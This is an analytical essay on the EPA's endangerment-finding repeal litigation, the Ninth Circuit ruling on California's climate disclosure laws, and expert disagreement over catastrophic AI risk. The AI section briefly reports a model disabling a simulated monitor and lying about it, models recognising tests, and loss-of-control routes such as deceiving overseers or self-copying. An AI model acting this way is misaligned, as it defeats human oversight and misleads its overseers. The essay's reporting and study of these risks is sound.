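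In its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA concluded that section 202(a)(1) does not authorize standards "in response to global climate change concerns", and that standards for new vehicles make no material difference to the dangers it identified in 2009. It did not adopt the other grounds it had proposed. In a footnote quoted by Inside Climate News, it wrote that it "is not relying" on the Energy Department's report for any part of the decision. It also wrote that under its reading of the law it could not "resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context".

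The EPA had received more than 570,000 comments on the proposal, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Because the agency had dropped its scientific argument for the rescission, which the 114 health researchers had rebutted, it declared comments about climate science "out of scope" and did not have to answer them.

The agency had practical reasons for the retreat. In E&E News' *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal*, Meghan Greenfield, a former EPA lawyer, said she saw no plausible way to keep the scientific argument without the report. Other lawyers said that replacing it with different evidence would have required a new proposal and perhaps months of delay. Greenfield later joined the litigation on the side of a business group challenging the repeal, but Dessler and Roger Pielke, a political scientist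 more sympathetic to the EPA, also thought the agency was better off without the report. Pielke's *Making Sense of the EPA Endangerment Finding Rule* argues that the repeal is entirely a matter of law.

Pielke is mostly right, but two of the EPA's arguments depend on facts about the climate. One is that the act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The agency supports this partly by describing the links between emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" for Congress to have intended to cover them. The EPA gave uncertainty as a reason to wait in 2003, and now uses it to support a narrow reading of the act, which a judge can accept or reject without hearing from scientists.

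The EPA's other argument is that the standards are futile. It calculated that keeping them would reduce global warming by about 0.007°C by 2050 and 0.019°C by 2100, and estimated that all emissions from American vehicles would add only 0.037°C by 2100. To produce these figures, the agency had to assume that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so here it was disputing the size of one source's share of the danger. Kranz and colleagues object that almost any source looks trivial if an agency divides the world's emissions finely enough.

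The EPA also criticized its 2009 approach. It argued that if anything that affects the global climate counts as a pollutant, the agency might even have to regulate water vapor. It also argued that it should have considered costs before finding a danger. But the Supreme Court in 2007 and the D.C. Circuit in 2012 had both treated the finding as a scientific judgment and left costs for the later step of writing standards.

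### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on February 18, 2026, the day the rule was officially published. A group of 24 states, along with cities and counties, sued in March, as did other challengers, and the court combined the cases. Another 25 states and the American Petroleum Institute asked to intervene, according to *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Martire, 2026), a case summary that includes the court's docket.

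The challengers' best argument is that the Supreme Court rejected most of the EPA's reasoning in 2007. The EPA answers that the Court has never reviewed the 2009 finding and has since changed the law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to find a statute's single best meaning instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Neither case concerned section 202(a), and Justice Stevens had called the definition of a pollutant unambiguous, so his 2007 ruling did not depend on deference. But none of the five justices in his majority is still on the Court. In a 2026 opinion about tariffs, which no other justice joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had already excluded greenhouse gases from the term "air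 pollutant".

Another weakness of the futility argument is that the public never had a chance to comment on the modeling behind it. The EPA relied on the Energy Department's report in its proposal, then replaced that analysis with new modeling in the final rule. In April, states and environmental groups petitioned the agency to reconsider for this reason. In June, environmental and public health groups sued over the procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On July 29, most of the challengers asked the court to pause the main case for 30 days.

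The court also moved slowly. In April it set deadlines only for preliminary motions, and by mid-August it had not scheduled the main written arguments. In the blog post *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, accuses the challengers of stalling. If the case lasts past January 2029, an administration that opposes the repeal could be left to defend it. The repeal has been in effect since April 20. Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) describes the EPA taking the same approach to power plants.

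### Why consensus was not enough

The scientific consensus protected the finding as long as opponents had to win on the evidence. Petitions failed in 2010 and lawsuits failed in 2012 because of it, and it is probably why the EPA dropped its own scientific case for repeal in 2026. Supporters of repeal had offered the agency scientific arguments. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office, for example, argued in its comments that climate science had not supported the finding even in 2009. The EPA did not rely on that claim, presumably because it expected judges to ask for the evidence.

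But a new administration can reinterpret the statute without persuading any scientists, and the result may last longer. If the EPA had withdrawn the finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have reassembled the evidence and restored it. If the Supreme Court instead agrees that the Clean Air Act doesn't give the agency the power to make such a finding, only Congress can change that. So a quick win in the D.C. Circuit might not suit the administration. Jeff Holmstead, a partner at the law firm Bracewell, calls it "the worst possible outcome", since officials want the case to reach the Supreme Court (Bracewell, 2026).

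The strategy has a drawback for industry. Monsanto escaped state lawsuits because the EPA had used its power to approve the company's label. An agency that disclaims power over greenhouse gases gives companies less protection of this kind. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal nuisance suit against power companies over their emissions, reasoning that Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating them. The Harvard program thinks the repeal could make such suits possible again and encourage states to adopt their own climate rules, as California has begun to do with its climate reporting laws.

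Congress could have avoided much of this by writing the emission limits into the act. A later administration would then have needed a vote in Congress to remove them. Under section 202(a), all the vehicle limits rested on one official's judgment, which a successor could withdraw.

A finding of danger would be easier to withdraw if credible experts disagreed about it. The EPA could not find enough credible scientists to support disputing the danger directly, so it had to take a legally risky route around the 2007 decision. If respectable experts had been evenly divided, the agency could have cited the doubters, explained why it now found them more convincing, and had a good chance of defending the change in court.

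## Climate risk reports: why emissions may be compelled and views about risk may not

When the EPA declared greenhouse gases dangerous, no company had to repeat its conclusion. But in 2023 California passed two laws that require large companies to publish climate information themselves. Business groups sued on free-speech grounds, and on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on their appeal in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The court let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases they emit, but blocked it from making them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or assess how climate change threatens their business.

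The business groups won on those risk assessments without having to show that scientists disagree about climate change. The majority objected that the state was compelling companies to express judgments.

### What the two laws require

The first law, SB 253, covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, in three categories that companies already used. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers the other indirect emissions before and after the company's own work. For a brewery, these include emissions from growing the barley, making the bottles and refrigerating the beer in shops.

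California's air regulator moved the first deadline for Scope 1 and 2 reports from June 30 to August 10, 2026, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). It later moved the deadline to November 10, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to start in 2027.

The second law, SB 261, would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their "climate-related financial risk" and what they are doing about it. The law defines this as a material risk of harm to a company's finances from physical or transition risks. Physical risks include floods and wildfires that damage a warehouse. Transition risks come from society's response to climate change, such as new laws, lawsuits and customers who switch to other companies.

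The law firm O'Melveny lists several existing reporting frameworks that companies could follow. The best known comes from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group of business and finance experts, which recommends that a company describe how its board oversees climate risk and how well its strategy would hold up under different amounts of warming. Companies that did not comply with SB 261 could face penalties of up to $50,000 a year.

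The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### Two rulings on company reports in 2024

California had already lost two cases in the Ninth Circuit over reports it required from internet companies.

The first law required large social media companies to send the state attorney general a report twice a year, for publication, on their moderation policies. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they dealt with posts in each. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued. Judge William Shubb, who also heard the glyphosate case, refused to suspend the law because he thought the reporting requirement passed the lenient Zauderer test.

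In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024) the Ninth Circuit reversed the district court. The judges held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they did not propose a sale and made companies reveal their opinions on politically charged subjects. A company that has to explain what it counts as hate speech is taking a position in a public argument, even if it is only describing its own rules. The judges applied strict scrutiny, which the state probably could not pass. They suggested that California could instead have required companies to disclose whether they moderate a category of speech, without having to define it, or perhaps to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. In 2025 the state agreed not to enforce these parts of the law.

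The Ninth Circuit had decided the other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a few weeks earlier. It concerned a 2022 California law on websites and apps that children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a company had to assess in writing how the service might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and then plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected that this made its members judge other people's speech for the government.

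The Ninth Circuit agreed and kept the assessments blocked. The judges wrote that the law compelled speech by requiring companies to "opine" on potential harm to children. To opine is to state an opinion, and the law made companies form one as well. A company can look up how many children watched a video, but to report whether the video might harm a child, someone there has to decide what counts as harm and how likely it is.

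California answered that the assessments were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request. The judges held that the First Amendment still applied, as it can even when only the government reads what a company must write. A state therefore can't avoid the problem simply by keeping a risk assessment confidential.

The companies in the NetChoice case had a second objection, because the law pushed them to restrict lawful content. The climate laws did nothing like that, so if the judges blocked the climate risk reports, it would have to be mainly because the reports contained opinions.

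### The case for the reports, and against them

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups brought the climate case (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters). In August 2025 Otis Wright, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to suspend either law because he considered the reports commercial speech.

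Supporters of the laws argued that lenders and investors need this information. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) pointed to that year's Los Angeles fires and the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from extreme weather, and said that Californians need accurate information to make sound financial decisions. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice addressed the 2024 ruling in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* supporting California. It argued that the laws do not force companies to "opine" on climate change, and that the reports protect investors.

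That is a reasonable reading of the laws. A company can report that its warehouses stand on a flood plain without saying who caused the floods or what governments should do. Federal securities rules already require most companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks of investing in them, which requires making predictions. But SB 261 also covers private companies, whose shares the public can't buy.

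In its *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the reports were not commercial speech, were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the state had no record of deception to correct. The Chamber also argued that investors' "curiosity" did not justify compelling speech, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). Gibson Dunn, the law firm representing the business groups, objected that SB 261 applied even to companies that had never spoken publicly about climate change, and described the reports as state-sponsored advocacy.

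On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead, without explaining either decision. The business groups then withdrew their request that the Supreme Court block both laws. Three judges heard the appeal in January 2026. One asked how a company could discuss its strategy and its response to climate scenarios without making evaluative judgments, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*.

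### How the court treated each duty

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the outcome and dissented from the rest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion. The majority reached these conclusions:

| Duty | Commercial speech? | Factual and uncontroversial? | Test | Likely outcome |
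|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Yes | Factual, but the court did not decide whether the Zauderer test applied | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions | No, because they concern other people's conduct | Not decisive, since Zauderer covers only commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Climate risk reports (SB 261) | No, because they require subjective assessments | Subjective, so not purely factual | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

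Judge Nguyen treated a company's own emissions as commercial information because they are facts about its operations and matter to people deciding whether to invest. She wrote that emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions can signal a risk of lower returns. She distinguished the law from others that had recently faced strict scrutiny because it did not require companies to accept blame for their emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

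She then applied intermediate scrutiny, the test from the Central Hudson case. The state had substantial interests in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. It also had evidence from studies, which had found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments required Scope 1 and 2 reports. The FDA had lacked such evidence for its first cigarette pictures. California also argued that the reports would stop companies from misleading the public about their environmental record, but the judges found too little evidence of this, according to Morrison Foerster.

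A company usually calculates its emissions rather than measuring them directly, for example by multiplying the fuel it burned by a standard figure for the carbon dioxide each unit of that fuel releases. But two accountants who start with the same fuel bills and use the same method should get about the same answer.

The Scope 3 requirement failed even though those reports also consist of numbers. Judge Nguyen wrote that they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are too loosely connected to the company's own operations and dealings with investors to be commercial speech. Accuracy was a serious problem under strict scrutiny, because a company would have to collect data from its suppliers and contractors or use industry averages, and the judges did not think either method would be accurate enough. The state also had no evidence linking Scope 3 reports to lower emissions.

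The business groups argued that California could produce its own estimates instead of making companies report. The majority rejected that argument for Scope 1 and 2 emissions but accepted it for Scope 3, because strict scrutiny, which applied only there, required the state to use the less burdensome method if it would work.

The majority also thought Scope 3 emissions were too remote from a company's own financial risk to matter to investors. This is less convincing for some companies, such as oil producers. Most of the emissions connected with an oil company come from customers burning its fuel, and a law that cuts those emissions would also cut its sales. An investor worried about such laws might reasonably care more about Scope 3 than about the emissions from the company's refineries.

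### Why the risk reports failed

The majority held that SB 261 compels noncommercial speech because it makes companies disclose "subjective ideological assessments", along with other information. In its view, the law in effect makes a company answer "a speculative and contested policy question" about climate change. Morrison Foerster explains that the judges distinguished climate risk reports from records of past emissions. To write a risk report, a company must predict events such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its business model and plans.

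A prediction that a state will tax carbon by 2035 will turn out to be right or wrong. But whether a company should close a plant because of that possibility depends partly on how much risk its owners are willing to take. The majority treated both kinds of judgment as reasons to apply strict scrutiny.

SB 261 failed that test because the judges thought California had less restrictive ways to achieve its goals. The state could inform investors by encouraging companies to report voluntarily, and it could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. It had not shown that the reports would reduce emissions.

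An order to cut emissions could cost a company far more than writing a report every two years, but a free-speech challenge to the order would be much weaker. California might still face other legal obstacles, because federal law limits what states can do about some sources of emissions, including new cars.

### Judgment, politics and science

In Morrison Foerster's summary, the majority objected that SB 261 makes companies express "value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". But neither Morrison Foerster nor WilmerHale describes the majority as relying on any dispute about climate science.

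But politics alone cannot explain the result, because the majority upheld Scope 1 and 2 reports, which are also about climate change. The climate ruling gives a state more room than the NIFLA decision on crisis pregnancy centers seemed to, at least under intermediate scrutiny. The state can require a company to report a measured fact about its own operations even if people argue about what that fact means. However, Judge Nguyen avoided the Zauderer test, so she did not have to decide whether emissions figures are "uncontroversial".

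Judgment seems to have mattered most, but it is unclear whether it would have been enough without the political dispute. A law that made companies publish predictions that are not politically disputed, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills, might survive. The majority objected to predictions and value judgments together, so it is hard to know which a future court would consider more important.

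A scientific consensus might have saved California's acrylamide and glyphosate warnings, but it offers little protection against the objection that a law makes companies guess about their own futures. Agreement that humans are warming the planet did not save SB 261, because climate scientists cannot tell a particular company which laws a future legislature will pass or whether its customers will leave.

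Expert disagreement can strengthen a company's objection to being made to state a risk. If specialists give very different estimates of how likely a danger is, the company can plausibly argue that any estimate of its own is an opinion. AI developers could try this argument against compulsory assessments of catastrophic risk. The argument is harder to make when a company has to report a number that experts calculate in the same way.

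A legislature that wanted climate information could try to stay within what courts permit by asking only for facts. It could require a company to list its buildings in flood zones, or to state how much it paid to repair storm damage last year. These facts would cover less than SB 261's reports, and investors would have to work out what they mean for the future. The legislature could instead require companies to publish risk assessments they have already written. Companies would not have to form new opinions, but they would still have to reveal the ones they hold, which might not be much safer from legal challenge after the X Corp. decision.

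The distinction between facts and judgments won't always be easy to apply. Someone has to decide which zones count as flood-prone, and maps of future flooding depend on climate models. A government could draw the map itself and make companies report which of their buildings fall in its flood zones, much as Berkeley relied on the FCC's exposure limit for phones. A company would then be reporting a fact about the map, although it might still argue that customers would take the report as an admission that its buildings are in danger.

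### What remains undecided

The November ruling covered only whether to suspend the laws while the case continues. The trial court has not yet ruled whether they are constitutional. It also has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is "severable", meaning the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If the requirement is not severable, the court could block the whole law, including the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

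Either side can also ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the usual deadline for a petition at around November 23, though courts can extend it. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* showed no petition in mid-November, and none had been reported by early December. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, repeated its support for both laws after the ruling. Morrison Foerster thinks the legislature may propose new climate reporting laws in 2027.

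## What experts disagree about when they disagree about catastrophic AI risk

A company ordered to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe would have the same difficulty as one writing a climate risk report under SB 261, because nobody can look up the answer. Specialists could not help much, since their estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it range from almost zero to almost 100%. An opponent of a warning or a safety law can show a judge that range as proof that the question is unsettled.

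Experts mostly agree about what current models can do, but they disagree about whether a future system could escape human control, how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, and what governments should do.

### The 2023 survey and its wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers. It reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted in October 2023. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

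The median is a poor summary because the answers varied so widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Another random group got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, twice as high. An outcome with one particular cause can't be likelier than the same outcome from any cause, so some of these numbers must reflect the phrasing more than a considered view. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question.

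They also warn that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Only about 10% of the respondents reported having thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans.

Chatbots now give much more uniform answers. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the question that had a median answer of 5%. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls and other human writing, so their agreement isn't evidence of a consensus among people.

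### Fifty deaths or the end of humanity

More recent exercises define the catastrophe more precisely, but each defines it differently.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered catastrophes. Its results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

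In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 panelists came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures.

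| Survey | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median researcher, 2023) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (median expert, 2026) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (panel mean, 2025) |
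| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert, 2026) |

These answers can all be consistent, because a disaster that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million. Saeri and colleagues also define catastrophe so broadly that an expert could count a large financial loss, a million deaths or the collapse of democracy. They caution that the figures summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that some panelists may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture.

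The definition matters for the law. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This threshold is much closer to the last row of the table than to extinction, although SB 53 covers fewer causes than the forecasters considered. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

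Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about an AI-caused event with 50 deaths than about human extinction. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In 2026, the median superforecaster put the chance of the event with 50 deaths at 70%, slightly higher than the median expert did. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if the event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

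Experts disagree about catastrophic risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The median expert thought a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was about five times as likely if AI could match the best humans at nearly everything by 2030 as if it were still only a capable assistant. So two experts who agree about how dangerous very advanced AI would be can give different probabilities of catastrophe if only one of them expects such AI soon.

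### What models can already do

Capabilities are much easier to measure. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) describes results on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software. The best models in 2026 succeeded on 83.1% of its 1,507 tasks, up from 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

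Results outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026 after it started using advanced models to look for them. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Checking these claims doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, because the bugs were real and engineers fixed them.

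Experts still disagree about what the results mean. The same skill helps a defender patch a program and an attacker break into it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain which side will gain more.

The International AI Safety Report is probably the best document to show a court, because people on both sides contributed to it. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts worked on this edition, which came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, has put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are also worried about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of such predictions. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, was among the writers.

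The contributors agreed on how to describe much of the evidence. Capabilities are improving quickly but unevenly, and criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This weakens the agreement about capabilities a little, because experts can agree on a test score and still doubt what it means.

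Forecasts about capabilities are also easy to check. In spring 2026 a survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By January anyone will be able to see whether those forecasts were too low.

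### Whether a system could escape control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can only at extreme cost. For this to happen, they say, a system would need the ability to undermine its overseers, for example by deceiving them or copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and somebody would have to deploy it where it could do serious harm, such as in a power grid or a bank.

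In February, based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were getting better at some of them. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then produced false statements about what it had done. A worried expert sees this as an early version of the danger, while a skeptic may reply that the model did roughly what it was told to do.

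By July the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, had gone somewhat further. Its members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions, that evidence of violations was accumulating, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Both groups of scientists treated the likelihood of a severe loss of control as unresolved.

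Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about 10% of those he emailed, to find out why experts disagree about catastrophic risk (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can switch off if it misbehaves, while people in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

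The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an advanced system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Some skeptics may not have considered the argument. But people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about AI safety, so worry could lead to familiarity rather than the other way around. Field's sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

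People who understand each other's arguments do not always come to agree. In an earlier project, 22 forecasters and specialists from opposing camps spent weeks discussing their differences, and by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

### The skeptics' case

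Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because an invention has little effect until people build products with it and organizations change how they work to use those products. These changes happen most slowly where mistakes can kill people. The slow pace would give society time to notice problems and fix them.

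They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable model can't move money or open a valve unless somebody connects it to the bank or the valve. People can therefore limit its permissions, monitor what it does and build in emergency stops, as they do with other dangerous machinery, without first working out how to give it the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of one.

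Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is more dismissive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%. He argues that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce that desire. He says engineers will choose the objectives of future systems and build limits into them. He also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so he compares planning to control superhuman machines now to planning in 1925 to control jet airliners.

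Other objections concern priorities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogs arguments from public debates about AI. Some speakers thought other catastrophes are more pressing, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Others objected that people can use fear of doom to control regulation.

### The worried experts' reply

Worried experts answer LeCun's point about domination by arguing that a system can end up with a harmful goal without wanting power. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In a more capable system, such a mistake could be hard to notice and correct.

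Experts who expect AI to spread quickly can point to how fast people have taken it up. According to the UN panel, electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting it run a power station. That is fair, but the reply weakens as companies give AI agents access to email, code and payments.

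Monitoring is a harder problem for the skeptics because their confidence in ordinary controls depends on engineers noticing when a system misbehaves, which is more difficult when models recognize tests. Bengio and colleagues add that preparing for a loss of control could take a long time, which is a reason to start before anyone knows how likely it is.

The skeptics' best point is that nobody has the data to support these probabilities, and it applies to low estimates like LeCun's 0.01% as much as to high ones like Bengio's 20%. Published lists even give different estimates for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts him at about 50%. But people sometimes have to act without a reliable probability, and their decision should then depend on how bad the outcome could be and how much the precaution costs.

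### What should be done

Experts' opinions about the size of the danger don't determine their opinions about what to do. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

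The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. People who want more safety research can still oppose a particular law, as some did with California's SB 1047.

The international bodies leave the choice of policy to governments. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for proof may act too late. A legislator can learn from the scientific reports what evidence is missing, but not which of these mistakes would be worse.

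The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Comparison with tobacco, acrylamide and glyphosate

Unlike the tobacco companies' campaign, the argument about AI catastrophe looks sincere on both sides. Prominent scientists hold opposite views under their own names, and the people who spent weeks arguing in the 22-person project had little to gain by pretending. Companies can benefit from either position, because reassurance helps them avoid rules and alarm can make their products sound powerful, but nobody has shown that a company invented either one. As with acrylamide and glyphosate, a judge who wanted to disregard the dispute as manufactured would have little evidence for doing so.

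A bigger difference between AI and the chemicals is that AI's risks are harder to settle by observation. Epidemiologists can compare people who smoke, eat fried food or spray weedkiller with people who don't. The studies may be weak and take decades, but the data will eventually show whether the exposed people get more cancer. Nobody can compare planets with and without superintelligent AI, and only an actual extinction would settle for certain whether it causes one.

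Near-term forecasts offer an indirect test, since a group that predicts AI's progress better may deserve more trust about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and experts' 2022 predictions on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, so this test has not yet favored either one.

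Observation could do much more to settle disagreements about the smaller disasters in legal definitions than about human extinction. Investigators can establish whether an AI system contributed to an attack that shut down a hospital network, much as they establish the causes of plane crashes. Laboratories can already test whether a model can break into a simulated hospital network. A statement about a test result could become settled within months, while a statement about human extinction would probably stay open for as long as the question mattered. If "uncontroversial" means scientifically settled, a government has a better chance of compelling statements about test results.

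### Companies that call the technology dangerous

In the earlier cases, the government asserted the danger and the companies denied it, but some leading AI companies assert the danger themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, saying that "AI is a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In 2023, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

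*The Economics of p(doom)* puts the probability of an AI catastrophe, as estimated by Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at about 10–25% and notes that all three are still building the technology. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race to build it would go on without him.

These remarks are about future systems, but a court would care more about what a developer says about the model it is selling. Companies are more careful in those statements. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improved. Several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. In April 2026, developers limited access to models that were unusually good at finding security flaws.

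A developer's statement that it can't rule out a danger is much weaker than a statement that the danger exists. It is also the developer's own assessment, and the UN panel notes that companies set their own risk thresholds without standardized tests or outside verification. A government that based a required warning on the companies' wording would depend on what they had chosen to admit.

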